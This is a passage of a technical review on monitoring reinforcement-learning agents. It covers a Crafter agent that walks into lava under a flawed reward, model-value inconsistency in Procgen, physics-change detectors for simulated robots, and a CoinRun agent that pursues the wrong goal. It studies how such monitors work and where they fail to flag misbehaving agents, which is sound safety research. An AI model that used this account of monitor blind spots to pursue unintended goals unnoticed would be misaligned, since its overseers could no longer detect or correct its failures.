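Just before entering lava, the agent had two or fewer units of food, water or energy in 99.2% of cases. It still had full health in 57.2% of cases. The critic's prediction was negative in 71.84% of cases, and a negative value predicts more penalties than rewards.

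Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the reward. In their version of the game, entering lava carries no penalty, while starving carries a penalty of 0.1 for every health point lost. Once the agent has collected nearly everything, the main reward left is for regaining health, which it must lose first. Discounting makes the later gain worth less than the earlier loss. If the agent loses a point now and regains it 26 steps later, the total is −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁶, or about −0.023.

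Going without water is much worse than walking into lava. Under the original rules, a player without water loses a health point every 16 steps. If it starts at full health and never finds water, its discounted losses add up to about −0.44, compared with 0 for walking into lava.

The player's ability to end the game in lava without a penalty seems to come from the rewrite. Hafner gave dying no separate penalty because the player already loses reward for lost health. In the source code that Hafner (2021) published, lava sets health to zero, so a player at full health loses 0.9. Starving slowly loses only 0.44, so such a player would do better to stay out of the lava. Matthews and colleagues list differences between the two games in creatures and map generation, but don't mention lava. The documentation for a later version, EnvPool's *Craftax*, lists lava separately from death among the ways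 a Classic game can end.

### A badly specified reward

An agent with no false beliefs can also behave like this. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied an idealized agent that knows its environment exactly and gets zero reward after death. They proved that the agent will choose certain, immediate death whenever it can if all rewards are negative, and will avoid it if rewards are never negative and some can still be gained. Crafter moves from the second case towards the first, because its positive rewards run out while its penalties continue.

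The temporal-difference error would not reveal the problem either. Entering lava gives no reward and there is no next state, so δ = 0 + 0 − V(s). If the critic predicted −0.05, δ is +0.05, which means the death registers as better than expected. By this calculation, δ was positive in 71.84% of the lava endings, so a monitor that flags worse-than-expected outcomes would miss them.

The agent was tested on the same game it was trained on, and it pursued the reward its designers had written, so this behaviour should not be called goal misgeneralization. The reward itself differed from what people wanted, which was for the agent to stay alive and keep playing.

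Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with the same settings and a penalty of 2 for any death, including death in lava. They report that it no longer ended its episodes by entering lava, and that it was much better at the two hardest tasks, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant. The penalty makes it worthwhile to delay death, because entering lava now subtracts 2 from the return immediately, while starving 144 steps later subtracts only about 0.9 after discounting, including the lost health. The delay also gives the agent time to find water. The researchers trained only one agent under each reward, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

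In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) saw the same pattern with agents that have a memory. Without a death penalty, their agent ended its episodes early once it could unlock nothing more. With a penalty of 10, it survived longer and scored higher. In the dataset they recorded from two agents trained with the penalty, 13,800 of 20,000 episodes reached the 10,000-step limit, compared with only five of Naderi and colleagues' 10,000 episodes.

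The reward may not explain every death in lava. In 28% of cases the critic's prediction was not negative, so by its own estimate the agent had nothing to gain by ending the episode. Some of these deaths may have been accidents. The critic's predictions may also have been too low. After 100 billion training steps, the share of episodes in which the agent ate a ripe plant had risen from 20.3% to 52.8%, so earlier in training, an agent that ended its episodes early was missing rewards it could have learned to get. An agent that often ends its episodes early also gets little experience of what would have happened next. Researchers could measure how far the predictions are too low, if they are, by restarting the game from the states just before lava, blocking the lava, and comparing the rewards that follow with the critic's predictions.

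An engineer could have looked for this problem before deployment by searching for states where the critic predicts less than 0 and the agent can end the episode without a penalty. It is harder to judge whether a negative value would work as an alarm during play, because Naderi and colleagues don't report how often the critic's predictions were negative when the agent stayed out of the lava, or how many steps before the end they turned negative. Predictions stay near zero for much of a long episode, so false alarms could be common.

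## Disagreement between short and long imagined futures in Procgen games

The tests of the Crafter critic required researchers to know the game's rules. If an agent has both a learned model of its environment and a value function, an engineer can compare the two without knowing the rules. Filos, Vértes and colleagues introduced this comparison in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022). They estimate the value of one state several times, using the model to imagine a different number of steps each time, and measure how far the estimates spread. They treat a wide spread as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge rather than chance.

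### Several values for one state

The direct estimate of a state's value, V(s), involves no model. For an estimate with k imagined steps, a rollout of the policy in the model supplies the rewards r₁ to rₖ, and the value function stands in for everything after the last imagined state, sₖ:

Vₖ(s) = r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γ^(k−1) rₖ + γ^k V(sₖ)

Estimates from longer rollouts depend more on the model. Filos and colleagues call the set of estimates an implicit value ensemble. It needs only the model and value function that the agent already has, whereas an ordinary ensemble requires training several networks separately. A single rollout supplies all the estimates, and their standard deviation is the model-value inconsistency.

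Here is an example without discounting (γ = 1):

| Imagined steps | Predicted rewards | Value of the last state | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 + 1 | 4 | 6 |

The mean is 8, and the squared differences from it are 4, 0 and 4. Their average is 2.67, so the standard deviation is about 1.63.

The gap between the direct estimate and a longer one is the sum of the temporal-difference errors along the imagined path. In the example, the first imagined step has an error of 1 + 7 − 10 = −2 and the next has an error of 1 + 4 − 7 = −2, so the two-step estimate is 4 below the direct one. With discounting, an error i steps ahead is multiplied by γ^i. Model-value inconsistency therefore measures how far the agent's values are from satisfying the Bellman equation under the model.

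If the values and the model were both exactly right, all the estimates would be equal. In a random world, they would be equal only on average, so if the model samples its outcomes, an engineer has to average over many rollouts. Otherwise, chance alone will make the estimates differ.

### A score before the next state arrives

Model-value inconsistency can be computed from the current state alone, before the agent acts, whereas an ordinary prediction error compares a predicted next state with the one that follows. It can also be computed separately for each available action, by fixing the first imagined action and letting the policy choose the rest. With five imagined steps, a wrong value estimate for a state five steps ahead can increase the inconsistency before the agent gets there, provided the model predicts the route correctly.

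An agent can use the score to seek out unfamiliar situations as well as to avoid them. Filos and colleagues tried this with Dreamer, an agent that learns inside its own model, on a simulated walking task where rewards below 0.3 counted as zero. The standard Dreamer reached an average return of 570 out of 1,000. A version that planned with the average of the estimates reached 690, and adding a bonus for disagreement raised this to 1,000. Each version was run only three times, but the results are still decent evidence that disagreement marks places where the agent has more to learn.

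### A grid with one unvisited cell

Filos and colleagues also had an agent move randomly around a 5-by-5 grid for 500 steps, then deleted every transition into or out of the top left cell. They fitted a table of values and a model to the remaining data. The estimates disagreed more in the top left cell than in the visited cells, and the pattern of disagreement resembled that of an explicit ensemble of value functions.

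The grid gives no reward anywhere, so the true value of every cell is zero. The tables started from random numbers, and training could correct them only where it had data. The disagreement in the top left cell is therefore left over from those random numbers. If the tables had started at zero, as the blackjack agent's did, every estimate for that cell would have been zero, and the score would not have distinguished it from the other cells.

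In another test, the researchers raised the chance that a random action would replace the agent's choice from 10% to 50%. They measured how likely the agent was to end up in the unvisited cell if it always took the action with the least disagreement, and found this policy robust to the extra noise.

The agent avoided a cell that was missing from its training data, but it didn't detect the noise. Its values and its model came from data collected before the change, so the disagreement for each action was the same at both noise levels. An alarm based on these scores might have sounded when the noise pushed the agent towards that cell, but not because the controls had become less reliable.

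### Five games with new levels

Procgen is a set of video games that generate their levels at random, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Filos and colleagues used five of the games: Chaser, Climber, CoinRun, FruitBot and Jumper. Their agent, Muesli, learns a policy, a value function and a model that predicts rewards and values rather than images. They trained it on 10, 100 or 500 levels of each game for 100 million frames.

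Disagreement was low on the training levels, regardless of how many there were. It was higher on unseen levels, but as the number of training levels rose, disagreement on unseen levels fell and the agent's scores there improved. An explicit ensemble of five value estimates behaved similarly, though the researchers trained it only once, compared with three times for the main experiment.

The Procgen measurement uses only the estimates with one to five imagined steps and leaves out the direct estimate, which is the agent's plain value for the current state. In the example above, that would leave 8 and 6, with a standard deviation of 1. All the estimates it uses pass through the model, so the test compares short imagined futures with longer ones.

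Filos and colleagues also added fixed random networks to the parts of Muesli that predict rewards and values. During training, the agent can learn to cancel out their effect only in familiar states, so its estimates diverge more in unfamiliar ones. Without these networks, the extra disagreement on unseen levels might be smaller.

### From averages to single episodes

The Procgen results are averages over many episodes. An agent trained on few levels shows more disagreement on new levels and also plays them worse, but it doesn't follow that disagreement is higher in the episodes the agent is about to lose.

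Suppose the average disagreement is 0.1 on training levels, where the agent fails 10% of the time, and 0.3 on unseen levels, where it fails 40% of the time. If every unseen episode scored 0.3, an alarm with a threshold of 0.2 would sound in all of them, and 60% of those alarms would be false. The AUROC on unseen levels would be 0.5, which is no better than chance. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare scores from early in lost and won episodes on unseen levels. Filos and colleagues did not make this comparison or measure any lead time.

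*stable-worldmodel* (2026) made a similar comparison using the prediction error of a model that a robot plans with. On the PushT pushing task, the average error rose as conditions became less like those in training, much as disagreement did in Procgen. But the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even when conditions differed greatly from training.

Imagined futures can help predict individual failures to some extent. *DreamTest* (2026) uses learned world models to predict which configurations of an environment will make an agent fail. On five sets of unfamiliar configurations, it did about as well as or better than methods that use the configuration alone, though its AUROC on one set was only 0.63.

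### When the estimates agree on a mistake

Low disagreement is weak evidence that the values are right. Any model, however wrong, has a value function that exactly satisfies the Bellman equation under that model. If an agent uses the two together, its value estimates for a state will be the same whether it imagines a short or a long future.

The column of three squares shows how this can hide a failure. The agent always chooses down and values the middle square at 0.9. Someone then reverses the controls. The agent's model, learned before the change, still predicts a move to the bottom square and then a reward of 1, so the estimates with zero, one and two imagined steps are all 0.9. The disagreement is zero, but the agent moves up twice, leaves at the top and gets nothing.

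Some agents' training encourages this kind of agreement. Dreamer learns its values only from rollouts of its own model, so if the model wrongly predicts a reward behind a door, the values will come to include that reward. Muesli learns both its values and its model from real experience, and Filos and colleagues argue that this avoids solutions that are consistent but wrong. However, experience from before a change can't correct what the agent expects after it. Muesli's values and model also share the network that processes the picture, so if that network discards a detail, neither can respond to it.

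*Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives a formal example where running more imagined episodes doesn't help. A planner simulates each of two actions N times in a model where neither ever earns a reward. In the real world, one of them succeeds with probability p, but the imagined episodes are the same whatever p is. The planner breaks ties in favour of the useless action, so it never tries the other one. With an accurate model, p = 0.5 and N = 5, it would choose the better action 97% of the time. If the agent's values were also zero, its model-value inconsistency would be zero for every p.

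### Adding a model to a model-free agent

All the deep agents that Filos and colleagues tested were model-based. To use their method on a model-free agent, an engineer could train a separate model on recorded transitions and rewards. The engineer would then simulate the agent's policy in that model, as researchers did with Sokoban agents, and use the agent's critic to value the last imagined state. If the agent has only a policy, the engineer would also have to train a value function. In that case, the score would compare two networks that play no part in the agent's decisions.

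A separate model helps because the critic did not learn from it and is less likely to share its mistakes. The engineer can also keep training the model after deployment while the critic stays frozen. In the column of squares, a model that has learned about the reversed controls gives estimates of 0.9, 0.729 and 0, which have a standard deviation of 0.39. With the old model, the standard deviation was zero. But the model can learn about the reversal only from transitions that happen after the controls are reversed, so the warning comes early only for states that the agent hasn't yet reached.

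The separate model's errors would also widen the spread, even with a perfect critic. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves a bound on the error of an imagined return. The part of the bound due to wrong states grows roughly with the square of the rollout's length if there is no discounting and errors carry over from step to step without growing or shrinking.

The world model also has to stay accurate as the agent changes. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) combined a separate world model with the critic of a PPO agent to compare possible actions. Late in training, the comparisons with the largest differences in value were reliable 88–93% of the time if the model kept learning, but only 53–64% if it was frozen, because the frozen model had become less accurate as the agent's policy changed. Even if a deployed agent's policy stays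 the same, a distribution shift can take it to states that were not in the model's training data.

*VIPO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar gap to improve the model itself. The agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, and training penalizes differences between the values the model implies and the values learned from the data. This may well produce a better model, but it also removes some of the disagreement that a monitor would look for.

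### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether model-value inconsistency predicts an agent's failures. Researchers have tested a closely related measure, the disagreement among several separately trained models, with discouraging results.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three models to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a block. When they made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal size, but the models' disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm with a false-alarm rate of 5% went off in only 2% of the slippery runs. Changing the lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%. The slippery floor showed in how the block had been moving, but the models made almost no use of that information. Even on the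 normal floor, the rank correlation between disagreement and error fell from 0.56 for one step ahead to 0.22 by the fifteenth imagined step.

Khan and Šiljak suggest model-value inconsistency as an alternative because, they say, it is not the kind of self-assessment that failed in their tests. That is doubtful, because the signal comes entirely from the agent's own values and model. If neither accounts for the block's motion, a slippery floor would not by itself make their estimates differ.

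In long rollouts, disagreement may also shrink as the error grows. According to Khan and Šiljak, *Biased Dreams* (2026) found that some recurrent world models drift towards familiar states as they imagine further ahead. Khan and Šiljak did not find this in their own models, where disagreement kept growing over 50 steps.

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, compared disagreement among models with collisions, state by state, for a simulated robot moving among obstacles. The AUROC was 0.60, and making the robot avoid routes with high disagreement increased its collision rate from 26% to 34%. A small network trained on past collisions had an AUROC of 0.97 and cut the rate to 14%. Wang's explanation is that disagreement marks places where movement is hard to predict, and the robot is not close to hitting anything in most of those places.

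Model-value inconsistency might do better on this task, because it compares predicted returns, and a collision that reduces reward should change them. For the same reason, it would miss outcomes that don't affect reward, such as whether the Sokoban agent steps on the blue tile.

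## Detecting changed physics in simulated robots

Model-value inconsistency compares an agent's own estimates before the agent acts. Most monitors for changed physics instead measure how well a separate network predicted the next state, after that state is observed. Researchers have tested these monitors mainly on simulated landers, walkers and arms, altering the sensors, motors or gravity partway through a run.

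### How a forward-model monitor works

A forward model predicts the next state from the current state and action. Mittag and colleagues turn one into a monitor using only normal runs:

1. Train the network on 30 normal episodes to predict how the state changes at each step.
2. Score each new transition by how improbable the observed change is under the model. If the state is a single number, the score is e²/(2v) plus a constant, where e is the prediction error and v is its usual variance.
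3. Use 20 more episodes to find the mean μ(t) and the spread σ(t) of the score at each time step t. Convert each new score i into z = |i − μ(t)| / σ(t).
4. Average z over the last 20 steps.
5. Use another 20 episodes to set a threshold that 5% of normal averages exceed.

The third step matters because some moments are harder to predict than others. Suppose the score averages 4 with a spread of 0.5 at step 300 of a normal flight, and 7 with a spread of 2 at step 480, during landing. A score of 6 then gives z = 4 at step 300 but only 0.5 at step 480. Because z uses the absolute difference, a transition that is unusually easy to predict also raises it.

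Such a monitor can miss cases where the agent's own expectations are wrong, as with the reversed controls. It can also raise an alarm when the world behaves as the agent expects. Suppose an agent trained under many strengths of gravity, but the engineer recorded its normal runs under only one. The monitor would raise an alarm in stronger gravity, even though the agent had practised in it.

A monitor can also work without an agent. In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) used one on a real robotic crane with human operators. They recorded 80 normal runs and 160 in which something struck the load or cable, or a motor lost speed. Their monitor used only cameras and a model trained in simulation. Its average precision, a measure of how well it separates faulty from normal runs, was 26% higher than that of the best alternative. When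 a motor had lost a quarter or half of its speed, the monitor identified the right motor in 88% of cases.

### Fifteen detectors in six environments

Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors on a lander, a swinging two-link arm called Acrobot, three walking robots and the game Breakout. They trained ten agents in each environment and repeated the whole procedure for each agent. Their own detector, ACTI, had the highest average AUROC at 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM, an older monitor that uses several forward models.

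ACTI scores transitions by comparing its forward model with a reverse model, which predicts the earlier state from the later one. When the researchers removed the reverse model, AUROC did not change significantly and the alarm came 2.2 steps sooner, so they recommend using the forward model alone. Smoothing helped much more, raising AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 for faults of medium strength, but it delayed the alarm by four steps. Calibrating by time step added only 0.009 to AUROC but cut the delay by 16 steps.

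However, the figure of 0.958 is weak evidence about changed physics. It covers only the four faults that the researchers could test in all six environments. They created three of these (noisy sensors, missing readings and a sudden shift in the readings) by altering the recorded observations after the run. The fourth was a stuck actuator.

Results for changed dynamics varied much more. When the researchers scaled up every movement, ACTI's AUROC was 0.96 on Acrobot but 0.81 on the lander. Its AUROC on the lander was 0.72 when the scaling grew gradually. No detector had an AUROC above 0.65 on Acrobot when the dynamics changed only after a particular action. The researchers could not test scaled movements on the three walking robots because strong scaling made the simulations unstable.

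Larger changes are also easier to detect. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the earlier lander benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.61 when movements were 15% larger than normal and 0.93 when they were 120% larger.

### Why clean runs can look faulty

A forward model's errors often grow late in an episode, for instance when a robot touches the ground. Suppose a detector's error score averages 1 in the first third of every normal episode and 3 afterwards. If researchers introduce a fault after the first third and compare later scores with earlier ones, the detector will appear to find the fault even if the fault has no effect.

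Matched-time evaluation avoids this by comparing step 300 of the faulty flight with step 300 of a normal flight that has the same random seed. To test how much this matters, Mittag and colleagues took fault-free runs and labelled the last two thirds of each as faulty. Eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, separated the "faulty" steps from the earlier ones.

One detector in *OOD-RL-Bench* measures how quickly similar stretches of flight diverge. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 under matched-time evaluation, while PEDM's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. The first detector also had an AUROC of 0.81 on normal flights with false labels, so most of its apparent success on real faults came from the passage of time.

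Matching the time steps doesn't isolate the change in physics, though. After a fault, the faulty run and its matched normal run reach different states, so later scores reflect that difference as well as the changed physics. If a walker falls at step 350 and lies on the ground until step 1,000, a monitor can get a high AUROC from the 650 steps after the fall.

### Setting the alarm

PEDM also shows that a detector can rank transitions well but raise the alarm late. It had the best average AUROC in *OOD-RL-Bench*, but it raised the alarm an average of 272 steps after the fault began, out of the 334 that remained. It was late because its threshold was very strict, set at the highest score in a separate set of normal runs. For scaled-up movements, the delay was 297 steps. A detector that summarizes recent sensor readings took 27 steps, with an AUROC of 0.899 against PEDM's 0.927.

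In the later comparison, which used the 5% threshold and different faults, PEDM took 12.5 steps to detect a fault and ACTI took 11.1. But about 5% of normal steps also exceed this threshold, or 50 steps in an episode of 1,000. If these were scattered at random, the first would come after about 20 steps even without a fault. Smoothing clusters them, which makes the typical wait longer, but some of the quick detections may still be false alarms that happened to come just after the fault. A fairer test would measure how long the same monitor takes to raise an alarm in a normal run.

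### Two statistics instead of a model

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, do without a forward model. For each sensor, their detector takes the last ten readings and computes the mean and a similarity score:

k = s · exp( −d / σ² )

Here d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest reading and the other nine, while s and σ are constants the researchers choose. If all ten readings are 5, d is 0 and the similarity is at its maximum. If the latest reading jumps to 7, d is 9 × 4 = 36 and the similarity drops. An isolation forest turns the two numbers into an anomaly score. It rates a point as unusual if a few random splits can separate it from the training data. DEEDEE averages the scores over all sensors.

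It trains in about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM. It also had the higher AUROC in 23 of 24 tests with noise that is correlated over time. But on Reacher, the two-joint arm, PEDM was much better at detecting most severe faults in the commands or the physics:

| Severe fault in Reacher | PEDM's AUROC | DEEDEE's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Commands multiplied by a factor | 0.95 | 0.65 |
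| Noise added to commands | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Constant added to commands | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Body mass changed | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Outside force applied | 0.98 | 0.65 |

A likely reason is that DEEDEE does not use the agent's commands. An arm that moves too far for a given command may still move in ways that look ordinary. Aljaafari and colleagues also compared steps before and after the fault within the same episode, so drifting scores may have inflated some of these results.

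### What a guarantee covers

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector with a stated confidence level. The detector uses five networks trained to compress and rebuild the next state, given the current one. Its threshold is the value that a fraction δ of the networks' errors on normal transitions fall below. It flags a new transition as abnormal if all five errors reach that threshold.

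Prashant and colleagues say this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ for abnormal transitions, which would be 95% with δ = 0.05. But 95% of the normal errors also lie above the threshold, so a detector with one network would raise an alarm on nearly every normal step. They acknowledge that a high detection rate brings many false alarms, so they require all five networks to agree.

Conformal prediction, the calibration method used here, relies only on normal transitions. It can control the rate of false alarms but can't determine how large the errors will be under new physics, which weakens the detection guarantee. A single network catches 95% of abnormal transitions only if their errors are at least as large as normal ones. Requiring five networks to agree lowers the detection rate further, and if the networks' errors were independent, it would be 0.95⁵, or 77%.

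In tests with altered gravity, mass and other settings, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.86 across four environments. The researchers drew the settings at random, so some changes were probably too small to matter.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoid choosing a threshold. Their agent's model interprets each new image with the help of a memory of earlier ones. They compare this full interpretation with what the model would conclude from the memory alone, from the image alone, and from neither. The distance between two conclusions is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. An alarm sounds if this inequality fails:

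distance(full, memory alone) ≤ distance(full, neither) − distance(full, image alone)

If the three distances are 1, 6 and 2, there is no alarm because 1 ≤ 6 − 2. If they become 5, 6 and 4, the rule raises an alarm because 5 is greater than 6 − 4. The rule depends on a well-trained model, since the rule marks every image as new early in training.

### Monitors inside DreamerV3

DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, trains the agent's policy using a world model, so that model's prediction errors are a better guide to what the agent finds unexpected than those of a separate network added afterwards. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) keeps the world model running after training. At each step the model predicts the next 16 states, and the monitoring system averages the errors once those steps have passed, so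 the complete score arrives 16 steps late.

In one test, a force pushed a simulated lander up and to the right. The model's predicted images showed the lander continuing to descend while it actually flew sideways. The predictions then slowly converged with the lander's actual motion, until the lander had moved so far right that it vanished from the predicted image.

Another test shows why a single threshold can fail. A robot arm was holding a ball at its target when the researchers tripled the gear ratio of its elbow. The average error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0, but it had already peaked at about 1.5 while the arm was fetching the ball normally. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms during fetching would have missed the fault. The error in the elbow's speed showed the fault much more clearly.

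A model that adapts to changed dynamics can also hide a fault. Beddow and colleagues' crane model takes an estimate of the current dynamics as an input. If the monitor kept updating that estimate, the model might learn to predict the effects of a weak motor correctly, and its error would shrink. They therefore hold the input at its normal value when they measure prediction error, and check separately whether the estimate has changed.

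Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, uses an alarm to change how a DreamerV3 agent learns. Yang's detector follows the world model's training loss, because errors on fresh transitions proved too weak and noisy. It standardizes each reading against recent ones to get z, then keeps a running total:

S ← max( 0, S + z − 0.5 )

The alarm sounds when S exceeds 8. If a change raises z to 2.5 and keeps it there, S grows by 2 per reading and passes 8 on the fifth reading, which takes about 500 frames at one reading every 100 frames. The moving baseline stops the agent's own learning from causing false alarms, but it could also adjust to gradual wear and so miss it. Yang leaves that problem to future work.

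After an alarm, the agent cuts its store of past transitions from about 150,000 to the latest 10,000, and new experience soon replaces the old. Yang tested this on a simulated walker. When gravity doubled, the walker's average return between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change was 459, compared with 256 for an agent that kept its old data. When the motors' strength halved, the averages were 467 and 173. In these comparisons, Yang triggered the response at the known time of the change. For doubled gravity only, Yang also reports results with the detector triggering the response. The alarm sounded 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, and the agent still outperformed the one that kept its old data. The detector raised no false alarms before the change in three runs.

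Discarding old data can also hurt performance. When gravity rose by only 50%, the agent that kept its data recovered to a return of about 900, while the one that discarded it reached about 716. In Domberg and Schildbach's test, the same increase made a walker that had stopped learning fall repeatedly. An engineer therefore can't determine the right response from a gravity alarm alone.

### When the model and the policy disagree

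Domberg and Schildbach assume that when the model predicts a transition badly, the policy can't handle it well either, because the model and the policy learned from the same data. Their experiments include exceptions, and they warn that prediction error is not a direct measure of safety.

In one experiment, researchers hit a flying quadcopter with a broomstick. The prediction error peaked, but the quadcopter rebalanced and the error returned to its earlier level. In the DEEDEE tests, light noise reduced reward by only 1%, yet DEEDEE detected it with an AUROC of up to 0.90. If an alarm stops the robot in such cases, the stop may cause more trouble than the disturbance.

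The opposite happened in Domberg and Schildbach (2026), *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*. They put socks on the rear wheels of a model car, which then sometimes spun out of control in corners. Reward fell by about 20%, but the average prediction error hardly rose. The error in the car's turning speed did peak, but averaging it with the errors in the other readings hid the peak. If 20 readings normally have equal errors and one error grows tenfold, the average rises by only 45%.

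Checking each reading separately would help with the socks, but not when every reading is predictable. For example, a drone trained inside a small room might drift out through an open door at constant speed. The forward model would predict each change in position correctly, because the drone moves the same way outside as it does indoors, but the policy may still be unable to steer it back.

Mittag and colleagues built their score for unfamiliar combinations of state and action to catch cases like this. The score didn't help in their tests, but all four faults in their main comparison disturbed individual transitions, so such a score may still be useful.

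*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) studies a situation closer to the drone's, in which an agent takes over from a state that another agent has reached. The physics is unchanged, but the agent sometimes fails. Its Q-values were lower in states where it failed than in states where it succeeded, so they gave some warning. But they were far below normal in both, so an alarm based on low values could easily go off when the agent was about to succeed.

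A monitor can also miss a change because the agent never encounters it. Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021), in *GalilAI*, point out that an agent's policy may not lead it to the part of the environment that has changed. They propose that agents run experiments to look for changes. Transition detectors also miss a changed reward: when Mittag and colleagues altered only the rewards, every such detector gave exactly the same scores as before. (The same blindness matters for CoinRun, where the agent can pursue the wrong goal without any change in physics.)

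One alternative is to monitor the policy's own activations. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes an alarm that does this for a robot picking up a bowl. In one failed attempt, the policy's features showed the gripper closing early but never showed it near the bowl. Unlike a forward-model monitor, the alarm needs examples of failure, because it learns from failed and successful attempts.

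### How much warning before a fall

None of these tests of forward models and world models measured the lead time before a fall or a loss of return. The delays reported above are a different measure, and *Standing Tall* (2025) also distinguishes the two for two-legged robots.

The order of events gives some indication of whether a monitor could warn of a drop in reward. When Domberg and Schildbach moved their model car's policy from simulation to the real car, prediction error jumped at once and reward dropped soon afterwards, so an alarm could have come before the drop. When the walker was in stronger gravity, the error rose at each fall. When a simulated four-legged robot's hind leg had weakened, the monitor detected the change by the drop in reward, which is too late to warn of it.

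Measured lead times come from detectors trained to recognize falls. *SafeFall* (2025) trained a detector for a humanoid robot that gave 410 milliseconds of warning before the robot hit the ground and wrongly classified well below 0.1% of stable states as falls. A version trained with different labels gave 1.22 seconds of warning, but its false-alarm rate was 4.1%.

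## A CoinRun agent that pursues the wrong goal

Monitors for changed physics check for transitions that a model did not predict. But an agent can also fail when every transition matches the prediction, because it is pursuing the wrong goal. A well-known example comes from CoinRun, one of the Procgen games.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and pits to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

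The agent still collects many coins because they often lie in its way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that picks at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the coin is in view behind the agent, which jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall.

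If an alarm sounded in every level with a misplaced coin, about 59% of the alarms would be in levels where the agent was going to get the coin anyway.

### The actor and the critic learned different goals

Langosco and colleagues tested the agent's critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic assigned much higher values to images from the end of a level than to others, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

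This test resembles the ones that Naderi and colleagues ran on their Crafter agent, and it could have given a warning before deployment. A coin just ahead of the agent should raise the value, and here it did not. But an engineer would run it only if they already suspected the agent might ignore the coin.

The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. In the episode they show, the critic's value peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually is in training. An agent seeking the highest value would have stayed there or come back. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. The actor seems to have learned to move right, and the critic to value being at the wall. A monitor that reads only the critic would therefore track a different goal from the one the agent pursues.

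### Why a transition monitor may miss the failure

There is a simple argument that transition monitors can't detect this failure. The agent runs and jumps competently, so its implicit predictions about movement must be right. A transition monitor reacts only to wrong predictions, so it will raise no alarm as the agent runs past the coin.

It is plausible but not certain that a competent agent makes correct predictions. Richens and colleagues proved that agents capable of pursuing many multi-step goals must have learned accurate dynamics, but the CoinRun agent pursues only one goal. It might jump at the right moment without predicting where it will land.

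The agent's values also make predictions about reward, not just movement. In training, a successful level always ended beside the right-hand wall. The critic's high value there implies that a reward is about to arrive, which is wrong if the coin is somewhere else. The physics is the same as in training, where touching the coin ended the level and touching the wall did not. This false prediction is still an expectation gap in the strict sense, but it appears only at the wall, after the agent has passed the coin.

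Even then, the temporal-difference error may barely show it. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, and their agent has no memory. Suppose the critic gives the spot beside the wall a value of 10. The agent gets no reward and still sees the wall on the next step, so the value is 10 again:

δ = 0 + 0.999 × 10 − 10 = −0.01

The error stays this small for as long as the agent stands there. Suppose instead that the agent accidentally runs into a misplaced coin 100 steps before it would have reached the wall. The critic's value is then about 9.05, so δ is 10 − 9.05, or +0.95. A monitor that flags large errors would react far more strongly to this accidental success than to the failure.

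A transition monitor reacts to wrong predictions, and a prediction can be wrong even when the physics is normal. A forward model that predicts the next image was never trained on images of a coin in the middle of a level, so it might blur the coin or leave it out. The resulting error would give an early alarm, as soon as the coin came into view. But the coin takes up very few pixels, so the error might be small, and it would be the same size for an agent that was running straight to the coin.

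A forward model could also learn to predict when a level will end. Its training data would have the same ambiguity as the agent's, since the coin and the wall always appear together. If the model learned that levels end at the wall, its prediction would be wrong when the agent reached the wall. If it learned that they end at the coin, it would predict every transition correctly and raise no alarm.

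Another game in the same paper, Keys and Chests, comes closer to a failure with no gap between what the agent expects and what happens. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest gives a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Every key it touches goes into its inventory, as in training, so a monitor that checks these transitions has nothing to detect.

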